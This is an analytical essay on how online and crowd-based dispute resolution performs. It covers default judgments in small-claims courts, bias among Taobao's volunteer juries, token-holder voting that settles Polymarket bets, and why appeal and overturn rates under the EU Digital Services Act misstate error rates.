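Online systems can save time. In Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases* (2020), a mediator in Columbus, Ohio, said he was handling 23 disputes at once, when in person he could do only one an hour. Rule told Pew that online court cases took six days on average to resolve, compared with one to two months for many face-to-face cases. But people who log in and reach an agreement probably have easier disputes, which would explain some of the difference.

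A court's average case time can also fall because fewer people take part. Suppose a default takes 6 weeks and a contested case takes 20. With defaults at 43 percent of cases, as in West Valley City before the pilot, the average is about 14 weeks. At 59 percent it is under 12, a drop of more than two weeks even though neither kind of case has become faster. This could explain some of Utah's five-week improvement. To find out, the court would have to report times for defaults, settlements and hearings separately.

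In British Columbia's table, the default rate is 22 percent for small claims and 4 percent for condominium disputes, even though both go through the same tribunal and much the same online process. Condominium owners and their building's management are easy to find and have to keep dealing with each other, whereas a contractor or former customer may have moved or have no money to pay. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the website is unlikely to explain the gap, so access may not be the main obstacle.

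Taking part does not always help defendants, either. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that defendants who responded in Utah's district courts, which are separate from the small-claims pilot, often ended up owing far more than the debt claimed because of the state's rules on attorney fees and damages. Some people who ignore a summons may have judged their chances correctly. Changing the fee rules might make responding less risky, but better software would not.

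### What to do when only one side answers

Utah and the EU made opposite mistakes in handling people who don't respond to a claim. In Utah they lose by default, so a lender that files hundreds of claims benefits from a confusing summons. Under the EU's system a trader can defeat any complaint by ignoring it, because the case ends if the trader doesn't reply. An automated adjudicator must therefore be able to decide a case on one side's evidence, but it should require the claimant to do more than wait for a deadline.

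An automated system should first check that the absent party knew about the claim. In 2024/2025, British Columbia's tribunal decided 83 requests to cancel a default or non-compliance decision and approved 73 of them. It generally approves such requests because the respondent never received the notice. Software can record whether a message bounced or whether anyone opened the link, and it can try again by text, phone or post. If there is still no good evidence that the notice arrived, the case should go to a person or an ordinary hearing.

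A respondent who ignores the notice has not admitted the debt, even if they received it. British Columbia's tribunal generally assumes that a respondent who defaults is liable. Utah's court form, *Order Granting Default Judgment* (2019), lists the papers the judge has reviewed: the claimant's affidavit and summons, proof of delivery and the request for default. A program that accepted such papers at face value would turn errors in a lender's database into enforceable orders. It should require the loan agreement, evidence that the borrower is the person named in it, a record of payments and the interest calculation. A language model could check that these documents agree, and a simpler program could check the sums. Neither could detect a repayment that the lender had left out of all these documents. The decision should therefore identify which facts rest only on the claimant's word, so that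 the borrower can see what to dispute.

Two of the court rulings from British Columbia suggest how far the adjudicator should go in looking for missing evidence. In one, the court set aside a decision because the tribunal had not adequately considered whether people without lawyers needed a fuller procedure, such as an oral hearing, to settle the main factual dispute. In the other, the court held that the tribunal did not have to order an inspection that a contractor had never requested. The parties took part in both cases, but the same balance seems reasonable when one is absent. The adjudicator should ask the claimant about obvious gaps and refuse any part of the claim that the evidence does not support, but it does not have to invent a defence for the absent party.

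The absent party also needs an inexpensive way to reopen the case. Thompson had received the summons but did not know about the online system, and by the time the notice of judgment arrived four weeks later, she had missed the chance to negotiate there. A second notice, stating the amount and offering a free way to request reopening, should go out before anyone can take money from a person's wages. This would delay claimants with good cases by a few weeks, and some debtors would use it to stall. Allowing each person only one reopening without new evidence would limit the delay.

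Operators should also publish default rates for each frequent claimant. In West Valley City, five payday lenders filed 83 percent of all cases, so a court-wide average could hide a problem with one of the smaller filers. Developers should separate default decisions from contested ones in training data. A classifier trained on both could learn that borrowers nearly always owe what payday lenders claim, when the records show only that most borrowers never answered.

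## Can users judge one another's disputes fairly?

Human adjudicators are expensive, even for an online tribunal like British Columbia's, so some platforms ask their own users to judge instead. eBay's Indian site tried this in 2008 for disputes over feedback, according to Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*. Taobao began using juries in 2012. Its jurors were unpaid volunteers with no stake in the outcome. The betting site Polymarket sends its most contested bets to holders of the UMA token, who can gain or lose tokens by voting. Some of them have also bet on the event. In both systems, people make the decisions and software runs the voting.

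### Taobao's volunteer juries

If a seller on Taobao refused a refund request, the buyer could take it to customer service or to a jury. Jurors needed an account more than a year old and a good credit record on the site, and they had to pass an exam. They read both sides' evidence without learning who the parties were, and they voted without seeing anyone else's vote. A juror earned ten points towards a higher rank for each shopping dispute, whichever side they chose, so jurors had no reason to guess how the others would vote.

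Kwan and colleagues obtained data from Alibaba on every shopping dispute that the juries decided from June 2016 to February 2018. They report 618,329 cases in their data section and 630,000 in their introduction. In the months when the first side to reach seven votes won, the median case took 73 minutes, compared with the three or four days that Taobao's staff usually needed. At the beginning and end of the period, when a side needed 16 votes, the median was 22 hours. Taobao changed the number of cases it released at around the same time as it changed the number of votes required, so the smaller juries may not explain the whole difference.

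### How to detect bias without knowing who was right

Sellers complained that the juries favoured buyers. About 80 percent of jurors were buyers, and in the median case only a third of the votes went to the seller. That could reflect bias, but buyers may also have been right more often. Nobody knows the correct answer to each dispute, so the researchers looked for a narrower problem, in-group bias, which is a juror's tendency to favour their own side.

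The obvious test is to compare how often buyer jurors and seller jurors vote for sellers overall. The comparison could mislead if the two groups judged different kinds of case, but Taobao's allocation of cases makes that less likely. The software sorted cases into batches at random, sent each batch to a random selection of jurors and shuffled the order for each juror. Taobao did this to stop jurors from coordinating, but it also gave the researchers something close to an experiment. The allocation was not fully random, because jurors had to be logged in, fast jurors could vote on more cases before those cases closed, and anyone could skip a case, though Taobao told the researchers that skipping was rare.

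The researchers also compared jurors within the same case. Suppose 12 people judge the cracked lamp, and the buyer wins by seven votes to five. Three of the eight buyers on the jury voted for the seller (38 percent), and so did two of the four sellers (50 percent). They all saw the same photographs, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain the gap of 12 points, although on a jury this small, chance easily could. Over 6.2 million votes, chance largely averages out. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

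vote for the seller = effect of the case + β × (1 if the juror is a seller, 0 if a buyer) + effects of the juror's age, gender, region and experience + random error

The first term accounts for everything that jurors on the same case had in common, so β measures how much more often seller jurors voted for the seller than buyer jurors did. β was 4.07 percentage points. Since about 40 percent of all votes went to sellers, a seller juror was roughly 10 percent more likely than a buyer juror to vote for the seller. The method cannot show which group was biased, and it would not detect a bias that both groups shared, such as trusting buyers too much.

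In the seven-vote period, the gap was 3.3 points when the first three jurors agreed and about 4.5 points when they split. It also grew after jurors saw the results of their earlier cases, if the majority had sided with the opposing group more often than they had. Kwan and colleagues think this feedback made jurors feel that their own group was under threat, and they warn platforms that showing jurors the results may increase bias.

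Experience made the largest difference. The gap was 23 points among jurors with no experience and 1.3 points at the median experience level across votes. That level is very high because half of all votes came from people who had judged more than 10,000 cases. Half of all jurors judged three or fewer, and the researchers' formula gives a gap of about 14 points for a juror with the median juror's experience. Juries overall were less biased than that because the most active 1 percent of jurors cast over 70 percent of the votes.

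The gap narrowed with experience even when the researchers compared jurors with their own earlier votes, which suggests that biased jurors quitting sooner was not the only cause. In the seven-vote period, though, this result was statistically significant only among people who had been active on many days. Regular jurors probably did learn, but there is less evidence that occasional ones did.

### A small effect on outcomes

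A biased vote changes the result only if the case is close. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers simulated 500 days of juries under the seven-vote rule, with jurors who joined, left, gained experience and voted in the same patterns as the real ones. They then reran the same cases twice, first with every juror voting like a buyer and then with every juror voting like a seller. If buyers were the unbiased group, sellers' bias changed 0.3 percent of outcomes. If sellers were the unbiased group, buyers' bias changed about 2.2 percent. Both groups were probably biased, with their biases partly cancelling out.

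This figure is low, but 2.2 percent of 618,329 cases is still more than 13,000 disputes. It would be higher on a platform with harder cases. When the researchers gave their simulated juries more evenly balanced disputes, the upper estimate rose to 3.1 percent.

The simulation's result is also not an error rate, because the simulation covers only mistakes caused by in-group bias. A jury without that bias could still believe a doctored photograph. Kwan and colleagues suggest that comparing the juries with Taobao's own staff could reveal more about the juries' quality, but they leave that to future research.

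### Why more jurors did not help much

Larger juries reduce random error, because jurors who misread the evidence in opposite directions cancel each other out, but they don't remove a bias that most jurors share. In a perfectly balanced dispute, an unbiased jury would find for the seller half the time. If bias lowers each juror's chance of voting for the seller from 50 to 48 percent, the seller wins 44 percent of the time under the seven-vote rule and 41 percent under the 16-vote rule. In a more lopsided case, a larger jury makes a slight bias less likely to change the outcome, so the two effects partly offset each other across all cases.

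In the simulation, moving from seven votes to 16 more than doubled the number of votes per case, but bias changed only 5 percent fewer outcomes if sellers were the biased group, and 17 percent fewer if buyers were. This is partly because experienced jurors tend to vote first, so a larger jury brings in more novices. In the real seven-vote cases, jurors who voted first had about 242,500 points on average, compared with 118,000 for those who voted seventh and 76,000 for those who voted thirteenth. Recruiting twice as many new jurors also brought in more novices, and bias changed 15 to 17 percent more outcomes.

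Saving experienced jurors for close cases was more effective. In the simulation, if the first five votes split three to two, as they did in 18 percent of cases, only experienced jurors could cast the rest. Bias then changed 71 percent fewer outcomes when sellers were the biased group and 41 percent fewer when buyers were, with almost no extra votes. Another version worked almost as well. In it, novices took over the cases in which the first five jurors had agreed, so that they could practise where their mistakes would do the least harm. But when the first five jurors all had to be novices, buyers' bias changed 54 percent more outcomes than under the ordinary rule.

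Kwan and colleagues assumed the link between experience and lower bias in their model, and they report no trial of these rules on Taobao. Still, the reasoning should apply to panels of language models too. If the models share a bias, perhaps because they learned from similar text, adding more of them will not remove it. An operator may do better to send split cases to a stronger model or a person. The operator would also have to check some unanimous decisions, because the whole panel can make the same mistake.

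### UMA: voters with tokens at stake

On Polymarket, people buy shares in an answer, usually "Yes" or "No". Shares in the winning answer pay $1 each and the others pay nothing. After the event, someone has to determine which answer won, which is easy for most bets but very hard for a few.

According to Polymarket's documentation, the process begins when someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that too, the question goes to UMA holders, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about 48 hours. The company said in a statement that only 0.21 percent of its markets had reached this stage in the previous 12 months, as quoted in the Barron's article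 *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026).

According to the documentation, anyone can propose an answer, but UMA has restricted who can do so since August 2025. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that the first approved list had 37 addresses. They included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and users with a record of accurate proposals. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) states that the aim was to reduce premature and low-quality proposals while keeping the dispute stage open to everyone.

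The final stage is staked voting, in which token holders decide a dispute by votes weighted by the number of tokens they have staked, or locked into UMA's system. The 2023 rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0* require votes from at least 5 million tokens, and the winning answer needs the support of 65 percent of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Stakers who vote for the losing side or don't vote forfeit 0.1 percent of their stake, and the winners share these tokens in proportion to their own stakes. UMA can change these figures.

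The system has no separate way to check which answer is true, so a "correct" vote is one that agrees with the result. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies this with a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too. UMA argues that voters who cannot coordinate are most likely to agree on the truth, so the software keeps votes secret until everyone has voted.

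### Why a voter may ignore the evidence

Suppose UMA holders have staked 20 million tokens, all of them vote, and the winning side has 80 percent of the votes. One voter has staked 10,000 tokens, worth $5,100 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents. If this voter's side loses, the voter loses 0.1 percent of the stake, or 10 tokens. If it wins, the losers forfeit 4,000 of their 4 million tokens, which the winners share in proportion to their 16 million staked tokens, and this voter receives 2.5 tokens.

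| | "No" wins | "Yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses "No" | gains 2.5 tokens | loses 10 tokens |
| Voter chooses "Yes" | loses 10 tokens | gains 2.5 tokens |

The evidence has convinced this voter that "Yes" is right. But several large holders have argued for "No", and the voter puts the chance of "No" winning at 70 percent. The average result of each choice is then:

- voting "Yes": 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.25 tokens
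- voting "No": 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.25 tokens

The voter is better off by five tokens, or about $2.55, for voting against their own reading of the evidence. Abstaining is no escape, because it costs 10 tokens. (Stakers also earn a regular reward that does not depend on how they vote, so they can come out ahead overall.)

In these sums, the voter's own opinion of the evidence matters only as a clue to what others will think. When the evidence is clear, this clue is reliable, and voters who want to be in the majority will vote for the truth. But the safest vote may be for the wrong answer if the evidence is ambiguous or a few large holders have made their views known. Bets that two people have paid to challenge are more likely than most to be ambiguous. Developers could recreate this problem by training a language model on past votes and rewarding it for matching the result.

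A bet on the outcome can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the same voter also holds "Yes" shares that will pay $10,000 if "Yes" wins. Voting "Yes" costs $2.55 more than voting "No" on average, so it is profitable if it raises the chance of a "Yes" result by just 0.03 percentage points. One small vote may not raise the chance that much, but a holder with 2 million tokens, a tenth of the vote, could decide a close dispute at a cost of about $510 at the same odds.

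Polymarket told Barron's that UMA's penalties create "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else the voter has at stake. The penalty is 0.1 percent per vote, which does not look strong on its own. UMA relies more on the value of its token. It argues that the token would become worthless if a majority voted dishonestly, and that a seven-day wait to withdraw staked tokens makes it harder for attackers to sell first. UMA concedes that attackers could probably still recover some of their money.

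This deterrent should work best against an obvious attack. It is weaker against a self-interested reading of an ambiguous rule, which may not affect the token's price at all. Token holders also have less value to protect, because by May 2026 the token had lost 98 percent of its peak price and all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million.

### Voters who bet on their own cases

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain records of UMA votes, which Chepkova (2026) summarises in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one in five disputes at least one voter had money on the outcome. Bloomberg reported similar concentration, with nine wallets accounting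 for about half of all the UMA tokens used to vote, according to a passage quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

Devor found that conflicts of interest were much more common. In a random sample of 50 bets that UMA holders had settled over a recent four-month period, 36 involved voters who had live bets on the question. In all 36, those voters voted the way they had bet. The difference between one in five and 36 in 50 is too large to be due to sampling chance. The two newspapers may have covered different periods or used different methods to match voters to bets.

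A perfect match between votes and bets does not prove dishonesty, because a person who sincerely believes the answer is "Yes" will both bet and vote that way. On Taobao, people were already buyers or sellers before a case reached them, so researchers could compare the two groups. UMA voters, by contrast, choose their own bets, so it is hard to tell whether they vote from belief or self-interest. A court would disqualify a judge who had bet on a case without trying to determine whether the judge's opinion was sincere.

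UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied to Barron's that the votes in question were "meaningless to the final resolution". That may be true of the count, but voters discuss disputes in public on the chat service Discord, where a large holder can influence others before the count. In late March 2026, a voter with about 10 percent of the vote announced a "Yes" there, and the odds of "Yes" on Polymarket rose to as much as 96.5 percent without any fresh news. Secret voting does little good if the largest voters announce their votes. Subtracting one voter's tokens afterwards does not show how others would have voted without the announcement.

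### When the facts are clear but the question is not

That announcement concerned a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Devor writes that dozens of UMA voters switched sides, and "No" won.

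Polymarket can issue such clarifications if they do not change the question's basic intent, and it asks voters to consider them. The voters who switched may have accepted Polymarket's reading of its own rules or expected everyone else to accept it, and UMA rewards them the same in either case.

The best-known dispute, in 2025, was over whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. He had appeared in a dark jacket that only some news outlets called a suit, and the market resolved to "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* compares the $242 million traded in this market with the $95 million value of all UMA tokens at the time. Critics worried that large token holders could collude to fix the result and collect on their bets. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30 percent of average turnout.

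Trading volume overstates the sum at stake, because it counts a share again each time someone resells it. Those figures imply an average turnout of about 22 million tokens, which would be worth only about $11 million at the May 2026 price. That is still not much protection for a market with tens of millions of dollars in payouts.

Another large dispute came in June 2026. In a market with more than $60 million in trading, people bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Two people proposed "No", and both times someone challenged the answer.

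Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that, under the rules, what mattered was when the company sold, not when it announced the sale. Before the vote, "Yes" shares were trading at 12 cents. Polymarket's reading evidently prevailed, since DeFi Rate reported that one trader lost $500,000 after the clarification.

The disagreement was about what the question meant. Better evidence could not have settled it, because the dates of the sale were in a regulatory filing and nobody disputed them. Polymarket could not override the vote, as The Defiant pointed out, but it had written the question, and its clarification gave each voter a good reason to expect the others to choose "No". Under UMA's rewards, that expectation is enough to make "No" the safer vote, whether or not it is the better reading of the rules.

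Polymarket also once refunded traders with its own money, saying publicly that UMA had got the answer wrong.

Disputes on Polymarket have become more common as the site has grown. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 of its markets had gone to arbitration that year, already more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June because people disagreed over whether an interim agreement met the requirement of "permanent" peace. A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's process for settling bets could be manipulated, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

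### What has changed since June 2026

According to Polymarket's documentation in November 2026, UMA token holders still voted on answers that had been challenged twice. The documentation did not mention any ban on holders voting on questions they had bet on.

The software behind the process has changed, however. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin examined a new program that connects Polymarket's markets to UMA. According to its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), the program records a result only after an approved "resolver" has finalised it. UMA's staff open each request for an answer, and approved managers can adjust the bonds and decide who may propose answers. OpenZeppelin treated all these people as fully trusted, and noted that the software doesn't limit how long a market can remain unresolved.

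According to the audit, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly. OpenZeppelin described this as the only option left if a change of settings blocked UMA's process, a fault UMA has since fixed. The audit does not specify when Polymarket may settle markets this way. If Polymarket also did so in ordinary disputes, it would have the final say, as its competitor Kalshi does over its own markets.

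Some markets do not need voters. When people bet on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down, a program settles the bet by comparing the average price at the start and end of the period. This works because the price data contain the answer. After the Strategy dispute, the analyst Eric Conner called for automatic settlement to replace token votes. But a program could have settled that bet only if someone had already specified in the rules whether the date of the sale or the date of the announcement counted, and such a rule would have left little to dispute.

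Polymarket may also replace UMA's token in dispute votes with its own, POLY, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. Polymarket has confirmed plans for POLY but has given no date. The conflict of interest would remain if POLY holders could still bet on the questions they decide.

### Can judges be informed without having a stake?

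The group UMA.rocks removed one of its members, a prominent UMA voter known as "Scout", over allegations of market manipulation. He has defended voting on his own bets, telling The Wall Street Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money on a question do have good reason to study its rules, whereas a token holder who has not bet may have only a few dollars to gain or lose.

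Taobao's juries are evidence against his conclusion. Their most active members had no stake in the result and learned by judging thousands of cases. Polymarket disputes led to 354 UMA votes in March 2026 alone, so a standing group of judges could gain experience there too. But they would need to be harder to corrupt than Taobao's jurors, because some people would pay far more to win a dispute over a $60 million market than anyone would over a $50 lamp.

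Banning people from voting on their own bets would probably not be enough, because UMA's voters are anonymous and anyone can bet from one wallet and vote from another. Taobao, by contrast, knew its jurors as customers with accounts more than a year old, and it assigned disputes to them at random, which made it hard for a party to find the right people to bribe. To copy this, Polymarket would have to verify who its judges were, assign disputes to them at random and pay them the same whichever way they voted.

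It would also have to take responsibility for choosing them. Chepkova writes that handing disputes to UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system, outside the jurisdiction of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. Polymarket's newer American platform is registered with that regulator and does not use UMA.

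## What do appeal and overturn rates show about errors?

Appeal and overturn rates don't measure how often a system makes errors, because the people who lose choose which decisions to contest. Companies often cite low appeal rates as a sign of good decisions, while their critics cite high overturn rates as a sign of bad ones. Polymarket, for example, defended its token votes by pointing out how few of its markets had needed one.

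### How a 2 percent error rate can produce a 55 percent overturn rate

Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong. People appeal 30 percent of the wrong decisions but only 0.5 percent of the right ones, and the reviewer never makes a mistake.

| First decision | Number | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Right | 98,000 | 490 | 0 |
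| Total | 100,000 | 1,090 | 600 |

Appeals overturned 600 of 1,090 decisions, or 55 percent, although the platform was right in 98 percent of all its decisions. The appeals left 1,400 mistakes uncorrected.

In general, let e be the error rate, a1 the probability that someone appeals a wrong decision and a0 the probability that someone appeals a right one. With a perfect reviewer:

overturn rate = e·a1 / (e·a1 + (1 − e)·a0)

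The overturn rate equals the error rate only if people are equally likely to appeal right and wrong decisions. In that case, appeals would be no better at finding mistakes than reviewing decisions at random.

Publishing the appeal rate as well does not solve the problem. A second platform could get 20 percent of its decisions wrong but hide its appeal form so well that people contest only 3 percent of the wrong decisions and about 0.6 percent of the right ones. Like the first, it would have about 600 successful appeals and 490 unsuccessful ones. Both platforms would report an appeal rate of 1.09 percent and an overturn rate of 55 percent, even though the second makes ten times as many mistakes.

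Multiplying the published appeal and overturn rates gives a minimum error rate. On both platforms, this is 0.6 percent, the share of all decisions that reviewers found to be wrong. The total error rate also depends on how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. One who is right 90 percent of the time would reverse 540 of the 600 wrong decisions and 49 of the 490 right ones. The overturn rate would be 54 percent, almost the same as before, even though the reviewer got 109 appeals wrong.

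### Why contested cases are unusual

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that trials have a similar problem, because the cases courts decide are not a representative sample of all disputes. If a driver hits a parked car in front of six witnesses, both sides can predict the verdict and save money by settling. The cases that go to trial are mostly borderline, because each side can reasonably expect to win them.

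Priest and Klein's model predicts that when few disputes go to trial and both sides have equal stakes, claimants will win about half of the verdicts, regardless of how strong the average claim is. But a manufacturer that fears many similar claims has more at stake than each claimant, so it may settle the cases it could lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Claimants would then win fewer than half of its trials.

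Social media appeals only partly fit this model, because they are usually free for the user and the platform does not bargain over them. But User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has something like a settlement stage, in which it passes each complaint to the platform, which can correct its decision before User Rights rules. Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases. One platform corrected its decision in more than half of its cases, and another in only around 2 percent. A platform that corrects its obvious mistakes early should lose a smaller share of the remaining cases than one that makes the same mistakes and corrects none.

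### When platforms review their own decisions

Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform before going to an outside body. Platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30 percent, of the 165 million decisions that users contested this way in the law's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

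Software made many, but not all, of the original decisions. According to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta removed 23.8 million posts and other items of user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 percent of them automatically. The automated share was 99 percent for spam, 15 percent for bullying and 11 percent for violence and incitement. Human reviewers work on the appeals, and the median appeal decision across Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours.

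The same report has the data to compare the overturn rate with the share of all removals that Facebook reversed. The percentages below are approximate because some appeals were about content removed before January.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored, as share of appeals | Restored, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
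| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of its cybersecurity removals as of its hate speech removals, although overturn rates alone make the cybersecurity removals look much worse. People rarely appealed cybersecurity removals but nearly always won when they did, while they often appealed hate speech removals and usually lost. Removals for nudity and for fraud have almost the same overturn rate, but Facebook restored a much larger share of the fraud removals.

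The last column is also only a rough guide to mistakes. Meta publishes a similar figure, the share of automated decisions it later reversed, and warns that some restored content did break the rules and that some mistakes are never reversed. For Facebook posts, this share was 23.1 percent in Italian and 9.7 percent in Polish. The software may be worse at Italian, but Italian speakers may also appeal more often, or reviewers of Italian posts may be more lenient.

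The differences between companies are even larger. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of the largest platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how any of them ended.

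Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. But YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that it receives many hopeless appeals or that its reviewers are reluctant to admit mistakes. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, 92 percent of the total for all the platforms, which is some evidence of hopeless appeals. However, YouTube itself judged those complaints to be unfounded, so the high number could also result from it rejecting good complaints too quickly.

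In its *DSA Transparency report* (2023), TikTok defined the error rate of its automated moderation as the proportion of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal, and reported a rate of about 6 percent. This measure excludes mistakes that nobody appeals, so a platform could lower its error rate by making appeals harder.

TikTok's announcement *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025 but does not explain how the company measured it. If that rate applied to the 27.8 million items TikTok removed in that period, about 220,000 of the removals would have been mistakes. Maynard's figures show that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the following six months. Those complaints presumably covered many other kinds of decision, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures without knowing what each one covers.

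### Did outside reviewers overturn 59 percent or 88 percent?

Users who are unhappy with the platform's answer can go to an outside dispute body, where people decide the case. One of the largest, based in Ireland, publishes detailed figures. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these results for the year:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
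| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre makes a default decision when the platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. Its staff overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of the 2,907 cases in which they saw the content. Counting default decisions as overturns raises the figure to 88 percent. The centre uses the lower figure as its headline rate.

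Nobody knows how many of the default cases the centre would have overturned on review. If it had upheld them all, the overall rate would be 17 percent. A better guess takes into account what the cases were about:

- **Content left up:** The centre reviewed more than 2,100 complaints that a platform had failed to remove something, and overturned 63 percent. It made about 1,100 default decisions.
- **Content removed:** It reviewed nearly 600 removals and overturned 52 percent, with about 1,200 default decisions.
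- **Accounts suspended:** It reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35 percent. Most of the remaining 5,000 or so default decisions were in this group.

If the default cases had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same kind, the centre would have overturned about 47 percent of all cases. This assumes platforms did not choose which content to send. If a platform sent only the cases it expected to win, its overturn rate on reviewed content would look too low.

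Complaints about content left up are also overrepresented, making up almost three-quarters of reviewed cases but only 39 percent of eligible ones. This is because the centre's staff can often view a post that is still up through the user's link, even if the platform sends nothing, but they cannot do this for a suspended account.

Three groups that campaign against hate speech or monitor it also raised the overall overturn rate. They brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of them. Without these cases, the rate would be about 54 percent. Such groups look for violations and know the rules, so they probably bring stronger cases than a user who is annoyed by a single comment. If more of them used the centre, its overturn rate could rise without any change in how platforms moderate.

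News reports often merge these figures. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* reported that the centre overturned over three-quarters of platforms' decisions in its first 1,500 rulings. Courthouse News reported that users won only about half the time when the platform provided the material.

Default decisions may also explain a sudden jump in the Europe-wide figures. According to the European Commission, outside bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard found that 85.5 percent of decisions by all outside bodies went against the platforms, and suggested that stronger cases reach this stage or that platforms are too lenient with themselves. But Appeals Centre Europe began taking account suspensions in June 2025, and platforms hardly ever sent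 it the content in those cases. A large increase in default decisions would raise the rate even if moderation and reviewing stayed the same.

User Rights' figures show a similar gap. Eder and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings in 2025, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights decided 66 percent of cases on the basis of missing information, nearly all of them in the user's favour. Its rate on reviewed cases is still well above Appeals Centre Europe's. The two bodies handle different mixes of cases and may also apply different standards, so this difference is not evidence that either is wrong.

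### Why platforms withhold content

Platforms have given several explanations. TikTok often said it could not locate the posts, according to Courthouse News. A YouTube spokesperson said Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, and noted that YouTube has its own appeals system, Columbia Gorge News reported. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and sent it the first pieces of content.

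The centre is sceptical of some of these reasons. It says platforms claim they cannot find content even when the user has supplied all the details the platform agreed were necessary. In other cases they send only the user's profile text, which is of little use. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Still, some of the difficulty may be genuine. Eder and colleagues write that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. An Austrian dispute body reported that complicated procedures for registering with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44 percent of its admissible cases.

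Platforms also have little reason to avoid losing by default. Unlike a borrower in Utah, whose wages can be taken after a default judgment, a platform can ignore the result because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. It still has to engage with these bodies in good faith and usually pays a fee. Appeals Centre Europe charged 95 euros a case when it began, according to heise online's *Social media complaints center decides against Facebook in the majority of cases*. Sending the content would have saved a platform at most 5 euros, the planned discount for winning.

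### Winning an appeal does not always restore the account

User Rights measures how often the disputed content ends up as User Rights recommended. In 2025 this happened in 64.9 percent of cases overall, near 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent on Meta's platforms. The measure includes cases the platform corrected early and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had to do nothing. A second measure counts only cases in which the user got what they wanted, which was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent on Meta's platforms.

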